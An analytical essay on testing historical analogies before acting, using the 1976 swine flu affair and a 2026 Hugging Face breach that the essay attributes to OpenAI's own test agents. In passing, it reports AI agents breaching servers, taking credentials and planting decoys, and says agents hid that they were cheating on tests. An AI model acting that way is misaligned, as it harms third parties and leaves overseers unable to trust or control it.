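An early statement from the president could settle the public argument for several days, because other officials would have to contradict him to offer a different explanation. First statements are often wrong even when officials know what kind of event they face. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, uses quotations as chapter titles: "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for Thursday, the second day, and "Going to Hell in a Handbasket" for Friday.

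Whoever spoke first would also have an interest in which explanation people believed. A company that feared it had lost control of the agent would benefit from talk of a foreign attack, and so would a president who had resisted regulating AI. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploited a model whose developer had government backing, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance. A government in that position might find an accident harder to accept than an attack. China would benefit if people believed it was an accident, but if it blamed American companies, Americans would probably suspect China more, even if the accusation were true.

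Talk of Pearl Harbor would not necessarily lead to retaliation. In the China and Russia games, uncertainty about the attacker kept the players from responding quickly, although one player said they "should be willing to jump the gun" in naming Russia. Over the ten days, officials might well talk publicly about an attack but wait for better evidence before using force. Even so, the accusation could make China less willing to help contain the agent.

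The memory of 2026 gives good reason to expect the opposite. Before the Hugging Face breach, few officials would have asked whether an American company had lost control of its own agents. Now many would, and so would the senators who held hearings on the subject. According to Curi, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately preparing for a public revolt against the industry after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off services such as banking, the internet or power. They also expect Democrats to move fast to shut down AI. If the executives are right about the public, "Chernobyl" or simply "another Hugging Face" might be the first comparison most Americans heard, and the president would look evasive if he blamed China without proof.

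That outcome would be likely in a quiet month, or if a company recognised the agent as its own and said so on the first day, but neither is true in the hypothetical incident. AI companies discovered most of the 2026 intrusions by their own models only months later, so a developer could honestly deny responsibility for all ten days. Meanwhile, officials who suspected an accident would have no company to name, while those who suspected an attack could point to the Chinese ships off Taiwan.

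## Methods for testing an analogy before acting on it

Officials will compare an unexplained failure with something, but they can check the comparison before they act on it. Ernest May argued in 1973 that policymakers could use history better. He later developed procedures for this with Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised Presidents Truman, Kennedy and Johnson. They taught the procedures to mid-career officials at Harvard and published them in 1986 as *Thinking in Time*.

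### Neustadt and May's procedures

In Neustadt and May's method, an official first lists what is known, unclear and presumed about the situation. When somebody offers an analogy, the official also lists the similarities and differences between the two cases. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, reports May's rule of thumb that people who cannot name at least three of each should keep discussing the comparison.

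In Khong's formula, the similarities show whether the present event shares feature X with the past one. The differences show whether something might stop X from leading to Y this time. A single difference that might prevent Y matters more than many that have no bearing on it.

The official then asks how the problem arose. Neustadt and May advise asking "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?" and drawing a timeline that starts well before the crisis. In August 1979, American intelligence reported a brigade of Soviet troops in Cuba, and some in Washington talked of breaking off arms control negotiations. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), an online summary of the book, quotes Cyrus Vance, then secretary of state, as saying that the unit had almost certainly been there since 1962. The intelligence agencies had forgotten about it. A timeline would have shown that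 the brigade was in Cuba long before the report.

In Neustadt and May's method, an official states the odds of each explanation or outcome before choosing a policy, and asks what new fact would change his mind. They call the latter "Alexander's question", after a public health professor who asked it in 1976 and got no answer. NASA's outline of their book groups both steps with advice to encourage disagreement.

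### Swine flu and 1918

In early 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had swine flu. Scientists believed a virus of this kind had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them in the United States. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what officials knew and what they did.

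By March, officials knew that one man had died, 13 had been ill and as many as 500 recruits had apparently caught the virus, so it could pass between people. Nobody had found it spreading at other camps, in nearby towns or abroad. It was unclear whether the virus would spread further, and also how severe it would be, because no laboratory could measure virulence. Leading experts presumed that a pandemic always follows when the flu virus changes as much as this one had, and many expected such a change about once a decade. They had little evidence for either belief beyond the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

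The comparison with 1918 rested on real similarities. The viruses seemed to be related, both infected healthy young men, and almost nobody under 50 had any immunity. But doctors now had antibiotics to treat the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. The virus had also been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s, and it had not been found outside one camp. The similarities gave good reason to expect that people could catch the disease, but any estimate of how many would catch it and die had to take the differences into account.

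On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, chaired a meeting of expert advisers. *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the meeting, reports that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent but did not share their estimates with each other. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, asked at what point they would switch from preparing to immunise everybody to stockpiling the vaccine. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

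If the advisers had stated their odds, they might have noticed that they were treating two risks as one. An adviser who gave a pandemic a 20 per cent chance, and gave any pandemic a 20 per cent chance of being as deadly as the one in 1918, should have put the chance of another 1918 at 4 per cent. If he had put both chances at 2 per cent, the combined chance would have been 1 in 2,500.

In a memorandum to his superiors, Sencer called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and mentioned the death toll of 1918 in a list of facts. On 15 March David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, met Sencer and then wrote to the president's budget director. *Cooper Endorses*, the next chapter, quotes his note. Mathews stated as fact what had been a presumption five days earlier, writing that "we will see a return of the 1918 flu virus" and that it was projected to kill a million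 Americans.

President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, 40 million of some 200 million Americans had received the vaccine by the end of 1976, but no pandemic appeared and public health officials lost credibility. The government suspended the programme in December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

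The lack of a pandemic does not prove that Ford was wrong, because an event with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. A better estimate of the odds might not have changed his decision. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that any probability above zero was enough, since no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had thought the risk too small to spend money on.

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government was bound to do something, but in *Reflections* they criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to buy eggs within about two weeks to grow the vaccine in time, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it into 200 million people. Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and held the injections until a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

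Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting: a vaccinated person took two weeks to become immune, whereas flu made people ill within days and could cross the country by air. Some sceptical officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which would have been too slow against a fast-moving virus. The dispute therefore depended on how quickly the disease would spread, and answering Alexander would have made that clear.

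The World Health Organization advised countries to wait and see. But it was influenced by how little vaccine most of them could make, so its caution doesn't show that its experts had handled the comparison with 1918 any better.

### Hugging Face on 16 July 2026

Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The table sorts what a careful official could have written down on the day of the disclosure. It draws on Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) and the reports by SC Media and ETV Bharat.

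| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers | Who had set the agent running, and with what instructions | Somebody had chosen to attack Hugging Face |
| It reached some internal datasets and credentials | What it was looking for | The agent was doing what its operator wanted |
| It took thousands of actions in one weekend, including decoys | Which AI model it was using | The model was a commercial one that somebody had tricked, or an open-weight one without safety rules |
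| The company had found no tampering with its public models | Whether it had taken customers' or partners' data | The agent ran on software made for security research |

An official outside the company would have had to rely on Hugging Face's account for everything in the first column. Even the finding that an agent had run the whole operation was inferred from the log, though the inference was well supported. Nothing in that column established that somebody had chosen to attack.

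The official could then have tested two analogies, the SolarWinds intrusion for an attack and Chernobyl for an accident. SolarWinds is a fairer attack analogy than Pearl Harbor because it also involved computer networks.

| | SolarWinds, 2020 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likenesses | The target supplied software or data to many others | The first public alarm came from people who had not caused the event |
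| | The intruder moved from system to system | Nobody responsible had yet spoken |
| | The intruder tried to hide what it was doing | A test was a possible cause, given the agent's software |
| Differences | Hugging Face had found its published software clean | An agent selects its targets, while radioactive dust drifts |
| | The Russians stayed hidden for months, not a weekend | The dust pointed to a reactor, but the log did not point to a developer |
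| | People directed the Russian operation | Few organisations run reactors, but anyone can run an agent |

Both analogies pass May's test of three likenesses and three differences, so the official cannot choose between them by counting. He has to ask which likenesses and differences bear on intent. The decoys would have misled him. They would have been the best evidence for an attack, because accidents do not normally involve concealment, but METR's president later told the Senate that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on their tests. The security-research software suggested a test, but a criminal could have used it too.

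A record of who had started the agent and what they had told it to do would have distinguished between the two explanations. The official needed to know whether any AI developer had been testing an agent that weekend and, if so, whether the developer's logs matched Hugging Face's. The name of the model would not have been enough, because a criminal can use an American company's model, and a laboratory can lose control of a model that someone else built.

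He could have written down that a match would make him drop the idea of an outside attacker, and then telephoned the few companies most likely to run such tests. A denial would have been much less informative, because developers discovered most of that year's similar intrusions only months later.

The lists also separate decisions with different deadlines, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted in 1976. Hugging Face had to block the entry point and replace the stolen credentials immediately, whoever was responsible, and did, but it had no deadline for naming a culprit.

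Anyone who fills in these lists now knows that the agents were OpenAI's and can easily pick out the clues that pointed to a test. An official who used the same lists on 16 July might still have thought an outside attack more likely. But his list of explanations would have included a lost test, which was not among the explanations in Hugging Face's disclosure.

### Evidence that structure helps

Neustadt and May supported their procedures with case histories and with surveys of which ones former students found useful. Students' opinions of a course are poor evidence that they later made better decisions. The case histories are also weak evidence. *Book Review of Thinking Time* (Garzon, 2023) cites an earlier reviewer, Margaret Jane Wyszomirski, who complained that their book does not compare its cases systematically. Readers therefore cannot tell whether officials who tested their analogies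 usually did better than those who didn't.

The book's main example of success is the Cuban missile crisis, but even the book's admirers disagree about what happened. Donato writes that the ExComm examined its analogies rigorously and that the Pearl Harbor analogy persuaded Kennedy, while Garzon writes that the committee promptly dismissed it. The secret recordings support Donato's claim that the analogy was influential, but not that it was examined rigorously, since Tierney found that nobody in the meetings challenged it.

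There is better evidence for a related procedure. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts relied on their unaided judgement. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict. An administrator then worked out a forecast from these answers, so the experts could not list several cases and then forecast by instinct.

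The unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, which is better but still less than half. *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green 2004), an earlier version of the paper, describes the forecasting problems as difficult, which makes the gain more impressive. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of forecasts were accurate. Collaboration between experts did not help.

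The 60 per cent figure doesn't show that an official can improve his forecasts simply by adding a second analogy. The experts who knew two relevant cases, or had lived through one, were not a randomly assigned group. They may have understood the conflicts better than the other experts did, and might have made better forecasts even without the procedure.

Researchers later tried a looser version of the procedure with 55 people who had some expertise in very large projects, and it improved their forecasts of whether such projects would meet their objectives. This result supports the general idea, but it does not repeat the experiment on conflicts.

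Attribution differs from both kinds of forecasting. Green and Armstrong's experts knew the parties to the conflict and had to predict what they would decide. Investigators of an ambiguous attack may not know who the parties are, and the correct answer may be missing from their list, as it was from Hugging Face's. Someone may also be planting false clues. But the attack has already happened, so investigators can look for logs and witnesses, while a forecaster has to wait. An official might therefore gain more from spending an hour finding out who was running tests than from a structured comparison.

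### Objections and replies

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* acknowledges that officials work under pressures that academics hardly know and that leave little room for thinking about history. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has no time to draw up a table of likenesses. But Kennedy took several days to choose the blockade, and Ford's officials had two weeks. A staff member can fill in the lists in less than an hour while others brief the president. The swine flu case also suggests asking which decision is urgent, since Sencer created much of the time pressure himself.

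Governments could do some of the work in advance. *The Strategy Leader's Craft* mentions a proposal by Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson for a White House council of historical advisers. The council could prepare short accounts of the cases officials are most likely to cite, though it would still have to match them to an unforeseen event.

A more damaging objection is that an official can use a checklist to make his favourite analogy look respectable. Sencer's memorandum had separate headings for facts and assumptions, and gave arguments for and against four options. *Sencer Decides* says he framed three of the options to be rejected. Everything under "Facts" may have been defensible, but the memorandum cited the 450,000 American deaths in 1918 without giving a figure for how likely a similar disaster was.

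But using an analogy also means making definite claims about causes, as The Strategist points out. Someone who compares Russia's demands on Ukraine with Hitler's at Munich is claiming, among other things, that Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons doesn't matter. He may be right, but he has to defend the claim once the differences are listed. The list works best if an opponent of the analogy writes it, since people look hardest for differences in analogies they dislike, as Johnson's advisers did in 1965.

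Some experts refuse to state odds. According to *Reflections*, Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud that they had put no number on the risk of a pandemic, and some of the scientists thought it unprofessional to express a personal judgement as a figure. Neustadt and Fineberg think Alexander's question is the best substitute, because a person can say what evidence would change his mind without giving a percentage. If he gives an answer so demanding that no evidence could meet it, his colleagues at least know that he is not going to change his mind.

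Historians also disagree about the source cases. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives Vietnam as an example. Some people conclude from the American defeat that the United States should respect the limits of its power, while others point to the atrocities that followed in Laos and Cambodia and conclude that it should use its power more assertively. An official has no time to settle this, but he can apply the lists to the source case as well and write "unclear" beside anything historians still dispute. If his argument depends on one of those points, the analogy cannot support it. In 1898 such a list would have helped anyone about to treat the sinking of the *Maine* as an example of Spanish treachery.

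The institute recommends comparing the present with two to four past episodes, so that no single one determines what people notice. This is sensible, but officials who chose Pearl Harbor, the attacks of September 2001 and SolarWinds would be comparing the present only with deliberate acts. For an ambiguous attack, they should include at least one deliberate act, one accident and one false alarm.

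Any two events differ in countless ways, so critics can always find a reason to reject a comparison. Hatz argues in her review of nuclear analogies that the differences can be informative, because they may show why a policy that suited one case would fail in another. For example, the log from the Hugging Face breach did not point to a source, unlike the radioactive dust from Chernobyl, so a government that copied the nuclear accident agreements for AI would also need a way to trace an agent to the people who started it.
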